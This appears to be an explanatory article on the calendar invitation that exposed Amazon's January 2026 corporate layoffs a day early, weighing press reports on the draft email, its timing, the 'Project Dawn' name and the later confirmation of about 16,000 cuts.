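# The email that revealed Amazon's January 2026 layoffs a day early

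## What was already known before the email went out?

On Tuesday 27 January 2026, some employees of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, received a calendar invitation containing a draft email by Colleen Aubrey, an Amazon senior vice president. Aubrey wrote as though the people losing their jobs had already been told, but they had not. The next morning, Amazon (2026) published a message to staff confirming that it would cut about 16,000 roles.

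Amazon had hinted in October 2025 that more layoffs would come in 2026. Five days before the email, three news organisations reported that a new round was close, and one of them gave an approximate size, a list of affected units and a likely start date.

### Amazon, AWS and the people involved

AWS sells computing power, storage, databases and AI services on demand to customers from start-ups to government agencies. In the last quarter of 2025 it brought in $35.6 billion, about a sixth of the $213.4 billion in net sales that Amazon reported.

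The layoffs concerned Amazon's corporate roles, meaning office jobs rather than warehouse and delivery work. Amazon's annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026), reports approximately 1,576,000 employees at the end of 2025, which news stories round to 1.57 or 1.58 million. Most of them work in warehouses. *Amazon to cut thousands of more jobs than previously planned* (Spencer and Day, 2023) cites a company spokesperson who put the corporate staff at roughly 350,000 worldwide in November 2022. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, wrote in January 2026 that Amazon had given no public figure since early 2023. The 350,000 figure would make corporate staff about 22% of the total, but it is three years old, and Amazon has both hired and cut staff since.

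Andy Jassy has been Amazon's chief executive since July 2021, when he succeeded the founder, Jeff Bezos. He had led AWS since 2006. He has pushed to remove layers of management, and in June 2025, GeekWire reported, he told employees that he expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink the corporate workforce over time. Beth Galetti, who heads human resources, which Amazon calls People Experience and Technology, told employees about both rounds of cuts. In *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, Galetti (2026) recalls that she was interviewing for a transportation role in 2013 when the recruiter asked what she would think of a job in HR.

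Aubrey joined Amazon in 2005 and spent most of her career building its advertising products. Since 2019 she has been on the S-team, the company's group of senior leaders, which had 29 members when Fortune (2024) profiled her. Her unit at AWS makes business software, and its most successful product is Amazon Connect, a system for running customer service centres. Her team also runs AWS Support and the AWS training and certification business, according to her company biography, Amazon's *About the Author*. The chief executive of AWS in January 2026 was Matt Garman.

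Outlets give Aubrey's title in two forms, apparently because it changed over time. The news agency Reuters, in a story republished as Allwork.Space's *Amazon Flubs Wednesday Layoff With Errant Internal Email To AWS Staff* (2026), called her senior vice president of applied AI solutions. Business Insider, excerpted in Briefly's *Some Amazon employees get 'Project Dawn' calendar invitation discussing upcoming job cuts*, and the Indian trade site Storyboard18 placed her at "AWS Solutions". Fortune reported that she moved to AWS in 2024 as senior vice president for AWS Solutions. By December 2025 GeekWire was using the newer title, which also appears in her company biography, so "Applied AI Solutions" was the current name when the invitation went out. She still held that title in November 2026, when Kerravala (2026) interviewed her for *AWS' Colleen Aubrey*.

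### The October 2025 round

On Monday 27 October 2025, Reuters reported that Amazon planned to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, beginning the next day. The story, which the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reprinted as *Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate job cuts, sources say*, relied on three people familiar with the matter. They warned that the number could change as Amazon's financial priorities shifted. Reuters described 30,000 as nearly 10% of the corporate workforce, but GeekWire later calculated about 8.5%, which is closer. It is under 2% of all Amazon employees.

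The sources also said that Amazon planned to train managers of the affected teams on the Monday for the conversations that would follow, and to start emailing the notices on Tuesday morning.

On Tuesday Amazon published a post by Galetti announcing cuts of approximately 14,000 roles, about 16,000 fewer than Reuters had reported. Either the sources had overstated the plan, or Amazon had carried out only part of it. Galetti's post gave some support to the second reading. She wrote that in 2026 Amazon would keep hiring in key areas while "finding additional places we can remove layers". This was only a hint, since she gave no number or month and paired it with a promise of new hiring. Journalists still took it as a warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported the 14,000 cuts that day "with more cuts expected next year".

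An Amazon spokesperson had declined to comment on the target of 30,000, and Galetti did not mention it. Through the autumn and into January, the figure was widely repeated but still came only from anonymous sources.

The October 2025 round also set the terms staff could expect if there were another. Most of the people affected had 90 days to look for another job at Amazon, and the company told its recruiters to favour internal candidates. Those who found nothing, or did not want to look, would get severance pay, help finding work elsewhere and health insurance benefits. GeekWire reported that Amazon estimated its severance costs for the round at about $1.8 billion, or nearly $130,000 for each role. In Washington state, where Amazon has its main headquarters, 2,303 corporate employees lost their jobs. Software development engineers were the largest group Amazon laid off there during 2025.

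Amazon had made larger cuts before, eliminating about 27,000 positions over several rounds beginning in late 2022. In January 2023, after The Wall Street Journal reported that the number of cuts would be far higher than expected, Jassy published a note to staff announcing 18,000. According to CBS News' *Amazon cutting total of 18,000 workers as tech layoffs mount*, he explained that Amazon typically waits until it can speak to the people directly affected, but was announcing these cuts early because "one of our teammates leaked this information externally". So staff with a few years at the company had already learned of two large layoffs, in January 2023 and October 2025, from the press before their managers could tell them.

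### The reports of 22 January

Reuters published the most detailed advance account of the new round, *Exclusive-Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say*. The story is datelined Thursday, 22 January 2026, though Reuters dated it to Friday in its follow-up on the errant email. It cited two people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because Amazon had not authorised them to discuss its plans.

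According to these two people, Amazon was preparing a second round of layoffs as part of a broader goal of cutting about 30,000 jobs. The round would be roughly the same size as October's and could begin as soon as Tuesday, 27 January. It was expected to affect AWS, retail, Prime Video and human resources. They said they did not know the full scope and that details could still change. An Amazon spokesperson declined to comment.

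Reuters also noted that the 90 days for workers in the October 2025 round would run out on Monday 26 January, the day before the new round was to begin. Neither Reuters nor its sources said Amazon had planned this timing, but it gave anyone tracking the 90 days a reason to watch that week.

Bloomberg and Business Insider published similar stories on the same Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) cited people briefed on the situation, who said the terminations could start as early as the following week. Unlike Reuters, Bloomberg also reported that Amazon had let managers make their cuts in October or wait until the new year. This would explain why one plan led to two rounds of layoffs three months apart. Galetti gave a compatible account on 28 January, when she wrote that many teams had settled their changes in October and others had not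 finished until then. Business Insider, citing its own sources, also reported that Amazon would cut thousands more corporate roles as soon as the next week.

Three newsrooms reported the same thing within a day, which is decent evidence, although some of them may have talked to the same people. Amazon's later announcement matched their reports fairly well. The company confirmed about 16,000 job cuts, when Reuters had suggested about 14,000, and announced them on Wednesday rather than Tuesday. Together with October's cuts, that made 30,000, the figure Reuters had published three months earlier and Amazon had declined to discuss.

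### What staff expected

Amazon employees had read the news about their employer. Briefly's *Amazon staff cope with looming layoffs by roasting Jeff Bezos' '2-pizza rule'*, another excerpt from Business Insider, describes an internal channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, with more than 26,000 employees. The company had announced nothing, and members were posting jokes and memes about the coming layoffs, some mocking Bezos's old rule that two pizzas should be enough to feed any team. The channel's size shows that talk of layoffs had spread far beyond a few well-connected people before the invitation went out, though not how many members believed the reports.

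A former employee told the BBC that staff had expected the second round for weeks and broadly understood that management wanted to cut around 30,000 roles in all. They expected a major round in January, then further redundancies until the end of May. The Kenyan site Capital Business republished the BBC article as *Amazon accidentally sends email confirming layoffs*. This evidence is weaker than it may look, because the person had left in the October cuts, presumably knew about the mood in January from former colleagues, and spoke to the BBC after the email was out. The 30,000 figure could have come from the Reuters story in October. The Slack channel and Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) both support the claim that people inside Amazon saw the layoffs coming. On the night of the email, Bloomberg described the recipients as people who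 had been anticipating thousands of layoffs. The former employee is the only source for the claim that staff expected redundancies to continue until the end of May.

Before Amazon had announced anything, the Indian newspaper DNA reported that people on employee forums and others familiar with internal conversations were discussing a further 16,000 job cuts, starting on 27 January. Both details turned out to be nearly or exactly right. People could have worked them out from earlier reports, since Reuters had given the date and subtracting October's 14,000 cuts from the reported target of 30,000 gives 16,000. The details might also have leaked from someone who had seen the plan.

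On Tuesday 27 January, before the invitation went out, Amazon announced that it would close its roughly 70 remaining Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go grocery stores and convert some of them into Whole Foods shops. It cut jobs in those divisions the same day without saying how many. This decision was separate from the corporate layoffs and did not settle whether they would go ahead.

### What was left for the email to reveal

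Someone at AWS who had followed the reports had good reason to believe that Amazon would cut corporate jobs in the low tens of thousands that week, including some at AWS. But every report of the January round had come from anonymous sources, and Amazon had refused to comment on the most detailed one. In the draft email, a member of the S-team wrote about the layoffs as a fact, which no one at the company had yet done on the record. The calendar invitation also gave a specific time, 5 a.m. Pacific on Wednesday 28 January, in place of the earlier "as soon as Tuesday".

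The email was less useful than earlier press reports for judging the scale of the layoffs. It contained no total, and Reuters, whose reporter had read it, still wrote that evening that the size of Wednesday's cuts was unclear. Aubrey was writing to her own organisation, so employees in retail or Prime Video could learn little about their own teams. She also didn't name anyone who would lose their job, so an employee who opened the invitation on Tuesday could be nearly certain that layoffs were coming the next morning without knowing whether they would be affected.

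## What did the email say, and how did it reach staff?

Business Insider, CNBC, Reuters, Bloomberg and the BBC saw the message, and their journalists quoted parts of it. A screenshot that appeared to show the full text circulated on Reddit. *Amazon Hit By Layoff Email Blunder* (Malik, 2026), published on the investors' site Stocktwits, reproduced it with a warning that the site had not verified it. The press quotations are more reliable, and they agree almost word for word.

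### The text of the draft email

Aubrey's email to her organisation was about organisational changes, according to Lacsina's summary in *Project Dawn*, an article for the Dubai newspaper Gulf News. In the passage that Briefly reproduces from Business Insider, she presented the job cuts as the next step in an effort that had already lasted "more than a year". She described that effort as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and wrote that it would make the company stronger and quicker to act for customers. At Amazon, "ownership" means employees treating the results of their work as their own responsibility.

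Virginia Business' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI and efficiency* (2026) shows that Galetti used the same three phrases, in the same order, in the message that confirmed the cuts the next morning. This is good evidence that the draft email was genuine, and it suggests that whoever wrote it was working from wording the company had already settled.

Aubrey then wrote that the notifications to affected colleagues "in our organization" based in the US, Canada and Costa Rica "have now been completed", but nobody had received one. In the version of its story that BNN Bloomberg ran as *Amazon bungles Wednesday layoff plan with misfired internal email*, Reuters said she was wrong. The BBC also reported that Amazon had not yet officially informed employees.

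Her sentence covered only her own organisation and three countries, a narrower scope than some of the coverage implied. A reader in Ireland or India, for example, could not tell from it whether notices there would come later or not at all. Afterwards, an Amazon Canada spokesperson told CTV News that the company's figure covered corporate employees worldwide and declined to give numbers by country, according to an editor's note that BNN Bloomberg placed above the Reuters story.

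Aubrey also referred recipients to a post by Galetti that was not yet public. Reuters noted on Tuesday that it had not appeared on Amazon's website. Bloomberg Law described it as a separate message from the human resources chief that did not seem to have been sent. Both descriptions fit the same document, since Amazon publishes Galetti's messages to staff on its website.

The other lines quoted in the press express sympathy. "Changes like this are hard on everyone," Aubrey wrote, adding that the decisions were difficult and that the company had made them thoughtfully "as we position our organization and AWS for future success". Reuters called the message a "commiseration email".

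The outlets quote that second sentence slightly differently. Reuters has "These decisions are difficult and are made thoughtfully". The BBC leaves out the second "are". Bloomberg's text, as reposted in Infinity Compliance's *Amazon bungles layoffs plan with misfired internal email*, also leaves it out and begins with "The" instead of "These". The BBC's wording is probably the closest to the original, because it matches Reuters on "These" and Bloomberg on omitting the second "are". The differences look like copying errors and don't change the meaning.

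In the draft, Aubrey referred to "impacted colleagues" in the third person, as an executive would when writing to a whole organisation after a layoff. People losing their jobs would have expected a separate notice, so receiving this email was not a sign that the recipient would be laid off.

### The calendar invitation

According to Business Insider and the BBC, the draft email reached staff inside a calendar invitation titled "Send Project Dawn email", for an event at 5 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 28 January. The BBC, in the article republished by Capital Business, reported that an executive assistant had sent the invitation, while Business Insider wrote that an assistant appeared to have done so. Neither named the assistant. Someone cancelled the invitation shortly afterwards, but employees had already seen it, and some passed the information to Business Insider.

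Reuters and Bloomberg describe the email differently. Reuters reported that Amazon sent a commiseration email along with an invitation to a team-wide meeting, and that AWS employees wrote on Slack that the Wednesday meeting was canceled almost immediately. Bloomberg reported that Aubrey's email scheduled a meeting titled "Project Dawn".

These accounts differ less than they appear to. Calendar programs deliver invitations by email, with any text the sender has added, and commonly label any event with invitees a meeting. Journalists working from screenshots or from what recipients told them could reasonably have described the same message as an email, an invitation or a meeting. It is harder to tell whether anyone at Amazon had planned an actual gathering for 5 a.m.

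The calendar entry was probably a reminder rather than a real meeting, although this is an inference and no outlet has confirmed it. "Send Project Dawn email" sounds more like a reminder than the name of a meeting. Somebody may have created the entry so that they, or Aubrey, would remember to send the email at 5 a.m. on Wednesday, and pasted in the text for convenience. That would explain the draft's strangest features. If the plan held, the notifications would be finished and Galetti's post would be online by then, so the two statements that were untrue on Tuesday would be true when staff were supposed to read them.

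The timing also suggests the same thing. 5 a.m. Pacific is a poor time to gather a team based largely on the US West Coast, but a sensible time to email staff in the three countries Aubrey mentioned, since it is 8 a.m. in New York and Toronto and 7 a.m. in Costa Rica.

This reading has a little outside support. Business Today's *Amazon accidentally confirms new layoffs in early email to AWS staff* (2026) cites Reuters for the claim that the email was meant to go out on the morning of 28 January. Reuters had written that Amazon sent the email and the invitation "hours early", which means nearly the same thing but is less specific about what the calendar entry was for.

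Recipients spoke of a meeting, which is the best evidence that one was planned. Aubrey may have wanted to talk to her organisation on the day of the cuts, as many executives do. But the recipients had only the invitation to go on, and their calendars would have shown a reminder with invitees much as they show a real meeting.

Even if the entry was a reminder, it is unclear how it reached staff, since a private reminder needs no invitees. The person who made it may have added the mailing list to keep the text and addresses together for the morning, without realising that the calendar program would immediately send the text to the list. This is a guess, as Amazon has not publicly explained the mistake, and none of the outlets that saw the message reported how the recipients came to be on the invitation.

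The reports also disagree about where the name Project Dawn appeared. Business Insider and the BBC put it in the title of the invitation. Bloomberg put it in the title of the meeting, presumably a shortened version of the same title. Reuters wrote that Amazon used the name in the email, while Business Today, again citing Reuters, said it appeared in an internal Slack message. None of the sentences the press quoted from the body of the draft contains the name, so the title is the best-supported location. If the title was a note from one member of Aubrey's staff to another, Amazon may never have intended the wider workforce to see the name.

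### From Tuesday afternoon to Wednesday morning

Seattle was eight hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in January. The sequence of events, as best can be determined from the reports, was as follows.

| Pacific time | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 27 January, afternoon or early evening | Late on 27 January or early on 28 January | AWS employees receive the calendar invitation, and someone cancels it soon afterwards |
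| Tuesday, 7:13 p.m. | Wednesday, 03:13 | Time stamp on Bloomberg's report |
| Tuesday, 9:36 p.m. | Wednesday, 05:36 | Business Today updates its story, with the cuts still unannounced |
| Wednesday 28 January, about 3:50 a.m. | Wednesday, about 11:50 | Reports that Amazon has confirmed the cuts are out by this time |
| Wednesday, 5:00 a.m. | Wednesday, 13:00 | The hour set in the calendar invitation |

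The first line has the weakest support, because Bloomberg and the BBC both say only that the invitation went out "late" on Tuesday. Bloomberg published its report at 10:13 p.m. in New York, where Bloomberg is based, so "late" may refer to New York time rather than Seattle time. The invitation must have gone out early enough before 7:13 p.m. Pacific time for someone to cancel it and for a reporter to obtain and read the text.

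Two sources give other times, but neither is a good reason to change the table. Lacsina, citing Reuters, writes in Gulf News that Amazon distributed the message "early on Tuesday". Reuters had written that it went out hours early, meaning ahead of schedule, and Lacsina seems to have misread that phrase.

AI CERTs' *Amazon's Corporate Communication Blunder Sparks Layoff Panic*, a blog post by a company that sells professional certifications, puts the invitation at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time, the cancellation at 11:07 and the first Reuters alert at 12:45 p.m. These times are best ignored, because the post gives no source for them and wrongly claims that no internal memo followed within 24 hours. Galetti's message went to all staff the next morning.

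About 8 hours and 37 minutes passed between Bloomberg's report and the first reports of Amazon's confirmation. People who had received the invitation waited longer, just under 16 hours if it went out at noon on Tuesday, the start of the afternoon. Much of that time was overnight on the West Coast. Throughout the wait, recipients had a senior leader's written statement that the notifications were complete, but the company had not said publicly whether this was true.

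Amazon's confirmation came at least 70 minutes before the time in the invitation. That order fits the draft, since Aubrey could refer readers to Galetti's post only once it was online. Amazon may have kept to its original schedule, or it may have brought the announcement forward by an hour or more after the mistaken email revealed the news. Reuters had reported the previous week that the layoffs could begin on the Tuesday, so the schedule may have been changing anyway.

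### How many people received it

Nobody outside Amazon knows how many employees received the email. Reuters first wrote that Amazon had alerted "many" AWS employees, in an early version of its story published by Malay Mail (2026). The fuller version on BNN Bloomberg dropped the word "many", and by Wednesday, in the story that Virginia Business ran, Reuters was writing that the email had gone to "some" AWS staff. Business Insider had also written "some", and the BBC "a number of" workers. The change from "many" to "some" suggests that the reporters became less sure of the scale, though an editor may just have preferred a safer word.

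The same Wednesday Reuters story said the email had unsettled thousands of workers. That number could include people who did not receive the email but heard about it from a colleague or read about it in the news. The German broadcaster DW used almost the same sentence but left out the number. The finance site Fintool says the invitation itself went to "thousands" of AWS employees, but gives no source. It may have taken Reuters' figure for unsettled workers as the number of recipients.

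Fintool and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Layoff 2026 Goes Out Of Hand As Firing Email Sent* both state that screenshots spread through internal Slack channels with over 36,000 employees. Neither gives a source for the figure, and it does not appear in Reuters, Bloomberg or BBC coverage of the email. The only Slack figure with a known origin is Business Insider's, for the channel of more than 26,000 members where employees had been joking about the coming layoffs. The larger number could refer to a different channel or to the same one after it had grown, or it could contain a mistyped digit, so it is not a reliable measure of how far the screenshots spread.

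### How staff reacted

Business Insider reported confusion and anxiety. According to Storyboard18, which relayed its story, some employees wondered whether they had received the message because their own jobs were at risk. They had reason to wonder, since they could not know how the sender had chosen the recipients, and the invitation had soon vanished from their calendars, leaving them little to check. Aubrey's use of the third person suggested otherwise, but that would have reassured few people the night before layoffs.

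Bloomberg reported that the message spread quickly across internal message boards and social media sites such as Reddit, where Amazon employees were already trading hints about the scope of the layoffs. They could learn only a little about that from the draft, which gave three countries, one organisation and a time.

Reddit users were angrier. Malik describes them attacking the name Project Dawn as spin and writing that the lives of 30,000 workers would be "malformed", not "transformed". One user, who claimed to have spent six years at AWS, agreed with management that the company had too many managers, and said many of them owed their promotions to flattery. Reddit accounts are anonymous, so it is unclear how many of these users worked for Amazon. The 30,000 figure was not in any passage of the draft that the press quoted. It had been in the news since October, and readers evidently interpreted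 the email in light of that coverage.

### What commentators made of the mistake

Much of the outside comment was short and unkind. The A.V. Club's *Amazon accidentally spoils own layoff news* (2026) treated job anxiety as now a normal part of working life, but presented it as new for a senior executive to tell staff that some of them had already been given the bad news, a day before anyone had.

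*AWS Accidentally Sends Layoff Email Before Official Announcement*, an article on the trade site emailexpert, said the episode exposed the risks of poorly controlled internal communications. It added that cancelling the invitation did not help, because the text had already spread. Cancelling an invitation can remove it from calendars but cannot delete screenshots, and in this case it may have made the original look more important.

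CEA (2026), a California employers' association, published a list of common layoff mistakes in March. It counts letting employees find out indirectly among the most common and painful, and gives as examples internal rumours, deactivated system access and "calendar invites with no context". In that passage it mentions Amazon only in connection with reports that some employees learned they had lost their jobs when their system access stopped working, before they had met with anyone. The calendar example may or may not be based on Aubrey's invitation. The association advises managers to work from a single announcement plan and to keep word from getting out before the final decision.

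Amazon seems to have planned how it would announce the layoffs. The draft only makes sense as one step in a sequence of individual notices, then Galetti's post, then a message from the head of the organisation. CEA also warns leaders against hiding behind human resources, and here a senior vice president was going to write to her staff under her own name. On this evidence, the failure was in how a document was handled, and advice about planning would not have prevented it.

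AI CERTs gives unsupported times, but its suggestion to limit calendar access for draft material comes closest to addressing the actual fault. A company could go further and keep such drafts out of calendar entries. It could also avoid writing that notifications "have now been completed" until somebody has checked. If the draft had left that part blank, the invitation would still have revealed the layoffs, but Aubrey would not have appeared to tell her staff something untrue.

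### What Amazon said about it

Amazon said very little about the email. A spokesman declined to comment to the BBC. On Tuesday, Reuters and Bloomberg each reported that Amazon had not immediately responded, and Reuters still had no response when it reported the confirmed cuts on Wednesday. Amazon's reply to CTV News was about the number of jobs, not the email. AI CERTs quotes Amazon as telling reporters that the invitation was "sent in error", but does not identify the reporters. The statement does not appear in the Reuters, Bloomberg or BBC stories, where one would expect to find it.

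So the word "mistake" came from the press. On the first night, Reuters wrote that Amazon "appeared" to have alerted staff by mistake, and the BBC wrote that someone had "apparently" shared the message in error, citing the quick cancellation. By Wednesday Reuters had dropped the qualification. The conclusion is hard to doubt, given the cancellation, the false statement about notifications and the reference to a post that was not online. No outlet has reported any sign that somebody leaked the draft on purpose.

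None of them has reported that Amazon apologized to the people who received the invitation, or that it disciplined Aubrey or the assistant. Amazon may have done either privately.

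## What was Project Dawn?

Amazon has not publicly explained the name. The only Amazon document known to contain it is the calendar invitation, titled "Send Project Dawn email". Everything else written about Project Dawn is interpretation.

The title referred to Aubrey's draft as the Project Dawn email. The draft was about job cuts, so the project had something to do with them. But the title would have made sense whether Project Dawn was the layoffs themselves, a wider reorganisation that included them, or just the plan for announcing them.

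### How the press read the name

In its first story, republished by BNN Bloomberg, Reuters stated as fact that Amazon had referred to the layoffs as Project Dawn. The next day, in the version that Virginia Business ran, Reuters wrote only that the email was "appearing to refer to the layoff plan" by that name. The later wording is better, because none of the sentences the press quoted from the draft links the name to anything.

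The BBC also read it as a code name for the job cuts. Business Chief's *Why Are 16,000 Job Cuts Happening At Amazon?*, which relied on the BBC for the invitation's title, described it as "widely seen as a code name for job cuts". FashionUnited's *Amazon unintentionally announces layoffs in mistaken email sent to employees* was less cautious, calling it "the tech giant's code name for the layoffs". IBTimes UK's *Amazon's 'Sorry You Lost Your Job' Email Arrived Before Anyone Told Workers* went further and described a "sweeping layoff programme" of that name. Both sites were retelling other outlets' reports, so their greater certainty did not come from new information.

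Business Insider described Project Dawn differently. GeekWire, citing that outlet's story, called the project "an internal efficiency initiative". TechRound, a British site about start-ups, wrote that the copy of the invitation seen by Business Insider mentioned Project Dawn, "described as an initiative to improve efficiency at Amazon".

TechRound's sentence literally means that the description was in the invitation itself, which would make it Amazon's own account of the project and the best evidence available. However, the passages that Business Insider, Reuters and the BBC quoted contain no such description, and a reporter who had one would probably have quoted it. More likely, Business Insider's reporter was summarising Aubrey's lines about reducing layers and removing bureaucracy, and TechRound attributed the summary to the invitation.

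The two readings are compatible, because Amazon described the layoffs as a way to make the company more efficient, but an efficiency initiative could also include changes that didn't eliminate jobs. Scott Dylan, an investor whom TechRound quotes, mentions Amazon's earlier target to raise the ratio of ordinary staff to managers by 15% and its "Bureaucracy Mailbox", to which employees sent more than 1,500 reports of unnecessary processes. Neither Dylan nor TechRound links these measures to Project Dawn.

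Some outlets did not interpret the name. CNBC said its meaning was unclear. Bloomberg Law introduced it only as the title of the cancelled meeting. Outlook Business' *More Job Cuts At Amazon?* noted that Amazon had not said what the name referred to.

One employee called "the project dawn email" solid proof "that tomorrow is legit", according to TechRound, which took the remark from Business Insider. The employee clearly connected the message with the layoffs expected on Wednesday, but may have learned the name from the invitation minutes earlier, so reactions like this are little help in establishing what Project Dawn was. TechRound places the exchange in a Slack group of more than 36,000 members. Fintool and IBTimes UK also use that figure, without a source, and it probably came from Business Insider too.

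### Did it cover all 30,000 cuts or only January's?

Several sites used the name Project Dawn for the whole reduction of about 30,000 corporate roles in October and January. IBTimes UK, for instance, wrote that the name "now accompanies" the largest workforce reduction in Amazon's history, then gave the figure of 30,000.

"Project Dawn" could reasonably be read as the name for both rounds of layoffs. Reuters reported that the January cuts completed a plan to cut around 30,000 jobs, and in the same story it used the name for "the layoff plan". Galetti's message also described the two rounds as one piece of work that some teams had finished later than others. If Amazon planned the cuts together, it might well have given them one name.

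But Reuters did not say that the name covered the October layoffs, and its phrase could just as easily mean the plan for that Wednesday. IBTimes UK wrote that the message sent by mistake exposed the name, which suggests that the name was not public in October. Amazon could have used it privately then, but nobody has produced an example.

Aubrey's draft also leaves unclear what Project Dawn covered. She called the changes a continuation of work that had gone on "for more than a year", so that work must have begun before late January 2025, at least nine months before the October round. Project Dawn would be older and broader than the 30,000 cuts if the name referred to all of that work, but smaller if it referred only to the changes Aubrey was announcing that week. Nothing in the quoted text suggests that it covered exactly the two rounds that journalists later added together.

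The claim that the name covered only the January round has somewhat better support. The invitation links the name to one email, due at a set hour on the morning of those cuts. Storyboard18 also took this view, describing the January cuts of around 16,000 as part of a restructuring plan "known as Project Dawn" and treating October as an earlier round. But this evidence doesn't show that the name covered only January, because the email could have been part of a project that had been running for months.

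The name could also have covered less than the January round. Aubrey was writing to her own organisation, and no outlet has reported an executive elsewhere in Amazon using the name. It may have been used only within AWS, or only by the people preparing her announcement. Fintool calls AWS the "core focus of Project Dawn", but this may only reflect where the email surfaced. But the draft's wording matched Galetti's message to the whole company, so the name, like the wording, may have come from a central plan.

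### Was it a programme to replace staff with AI?

A social media post claimed that Project Dawn was a programme led by Aubrey to replace staff with AI. There is no good evidence for this.

The post linked to a Reuters story, apparently the agency's first report on the errant email. The story did not report any programme to replace staff with AI or say that Aubrey led Project Dawn. Her only reported involvement was signing an email. The story also gave her title as senior vice president of applied AI solutions and said Amazon had tied the October cuts to the increased use of AI. A hurried reader could combine those two details with the project's name and arrive at the post's claim.

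Aubrey's job title is weak evidence too. Her unit makes software for AWS customers and does not decide how many people Amazon employs. Galetti announced the cuts across the company, and employees told Reuters that the cuts reached Alexa and Prime Video, which are outside Aubrey's unit.

The closest published support comes from Techstrong.it, a technology news site. It described Project Dawn, without attribution, as a wider effort to simplify Amazon's operations and bring generative AI into its corporate structure, with the January cuts as one part. Techstrong.it also wrote that the email warned employees they had already lost their jobs, when Aubrey was writing to her organisation about other people's jobs. That mistake is a reason to be careful with its description of the project. Even if the description were right, introducing AI into a company's work is different from running a programme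 to replace its staff, and Techstrong.it did not say that Aubrey led the initiative.

Amazon executives have commented on AI and jobs, but none is quoted in the coverage mentioning Project Dawn. AI could have contributed to the layoffs even if the project was not what the post described.

### Why companies use code names

A code name lets people discuss a confidential plan without spelling it out in every email and calendar. *Project Code Name* (Smith, 2026), an article in the newsletter Tedium prompted by the Amazon email, gives the example of Marissa Mayer's move to Yahoo. While Mayer was still at Google, she and Yahoo used the name "Project Cardinal" for the plan to make her Yahoo's chief executive, so that she could talk about it without alerting people such as her driver.

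Layoffs require similar secrecy because managers, human resources staff and assistants have to prepare before anyone tells the people affected. Smith also argues that a gentle name can make bad news easier to take, both for those delivering it and for those receiving it. He places Project Dawn among names he calls "new-agey abstraction", along with Newell Brands' "Project Phoenix" and the restaurant chain Red Robin's "North Star" plan.

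The comparison is imperfect because Red Robin announced North Star publicly and wanted people to like the name. Amazon never announced Project Dawn, so the Reddit users who attacked that name as spin may have been wrong to assume it was chosen to appeal to an audience.

Smith's examples also show that a project's name is a poor guide to its contents. Around 2015 the food company General Mills had three restructuring projects at once: Compass for its international business, Century for its North American factories and Catalyst to make its organisation more effective. Together they brought more than 1,500 layoffs. An outsider who saw only the name "Project Catalyst" could not have told which part of the company it concerned or whether it involved job cuts.

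Smith quotes Larry Osterman, a long-serving Microsoft engineer, on another weakness: "Code names leak." Osterman, who was talking about software, explained that the names reach the public and also remain in files and settings. Something similar seems to have happened with another set of Amazon job cuts in the same week.

### The Project Papaya notice

On 28 January 2026, the day it confirmed the corporate layoffs, Amazon also sent Virginia officials a WARN notice, the advance notice of a mass layoff that US law requires large employers to give. Amazon (2026) said it would shut five sites in northern Virginia and that employees would start leaving on 27 April. The closures were part of its decision to shut all its Fresh and Go shops, 72 by GeekWire's count.

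Virginia's state website hosts the letter under the file name "Amazon-Project-Papaya", but the name does not appear in the letter. Virginia Works (2026), the state's workforce agency, also omits it from its entry for the notice, which lists the employer as "Amazon" and the number of employees affected as 691.

The file name probably came from Amazon. A state official would have had little reason to invent "Project Papaya" and could easily have uploaded the document without renaming it. The person who signed the letter worked in "PXT Departures" (PXT is Amazon's abbreviation for its human resources division), so the people preparing the notice would probably have known an internal name for the closures. This is an inference, because neither Amazon nor the state has explained the file name.

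If it is right, Amazon had a "Project" name for at least one set of job cuts that week, which makes it more plausible that Project Dawn was also a name for job cuts. In both cases, the name appeared in a label somebody had attached to a document, rather than in the text Amazon wanted people to read.

The notice also suggests that Amazon gave separate plans separate names. All 691 people on the letter's list worked in the shops or managed them: 508 were retail associates, 159 were food production associates and 24 were managers. Reuters had described the shop closures as the beginning of the corporate job cuts, but if Amazon called the closures Project Papaya, they were probably not part of Project Dawn.

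One file name is not enough to show that Amazon names every round of layoffs. "Papaya" could have meant the closure of all 72 shops, only the Virginia closures, or just the paperwork. And because Papaya concerned shops, it doesn't help establish whether Dawn covered one round of corporate cuts or two.

### Has the name appeared since?

Later coverage has repeated the name without explaining it. People Matters, a human resources publication, linked the layoffs to "an initiative referred to internally as 'Project Dawn'", based on the same errant message. In July, Amazon confirmed cuts to its artificial general intelligence division. The statement quoted in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) did not include a project name, but this means little because companies do not normally put code names in press statements.

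A simple web search finds no later explanation from Amazon, and no court paper or regulatory filing that uses the name "Project Dawn". A court paper that uses it may still exist, since many US court records are behind a paywall. A lawsuit over the layoffs could also uncover planning documents that show what Project Dawn was.

"Project Dawn" was an internal name connected with the layoffs Amazon announced on 28 January 2026. It was probably a code name for those layoffs or for a plan that included them.

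## How did Amazon confirm the layoffs, and did more follow?

Amazon confirmed the layoffs on the morning of Wednesday 28 January 2026, in a message to all staff from Beth Galetti, its head of human resources. It published the message on its website later that day.

### What Galetti told staff

Galetti announced "additional organizational changes" and presented the January cuts as the remainder of the work she had described in October, not as a new decision. She wrote that many teams had finalized their changes in October, but others "did not complete that work until now".

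Galetti put the January round at "approximately 16,000 roles across Amazon". In October she had written that Amazon would reduce in some areas and hire in others, for "an overall reduction in our corporate workforce of approximately 14,000 roles". Read literally, the October figure is cuts minus new hiring, while the January figure counts only cuts. The usual total of 30,000 adds the two, so it may be slightly off as a count of lost jobs, though she may just have worded the figures loosely. Some of the people affected may have found other jobs at Amazon, and she gave no estimate of how many would.

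As in October, most US employees would have 90 days to look for another role at Amazon, and those who left would receive severance pay and other support. Outside the US, the timing would depend on local requirements.

Galetti did not repeat the October promise that recruiters would favour internal candidates. Amazon may have kept the practice without mentioning it. If it did not, the 90 days were less useful to people who wanted to stay.

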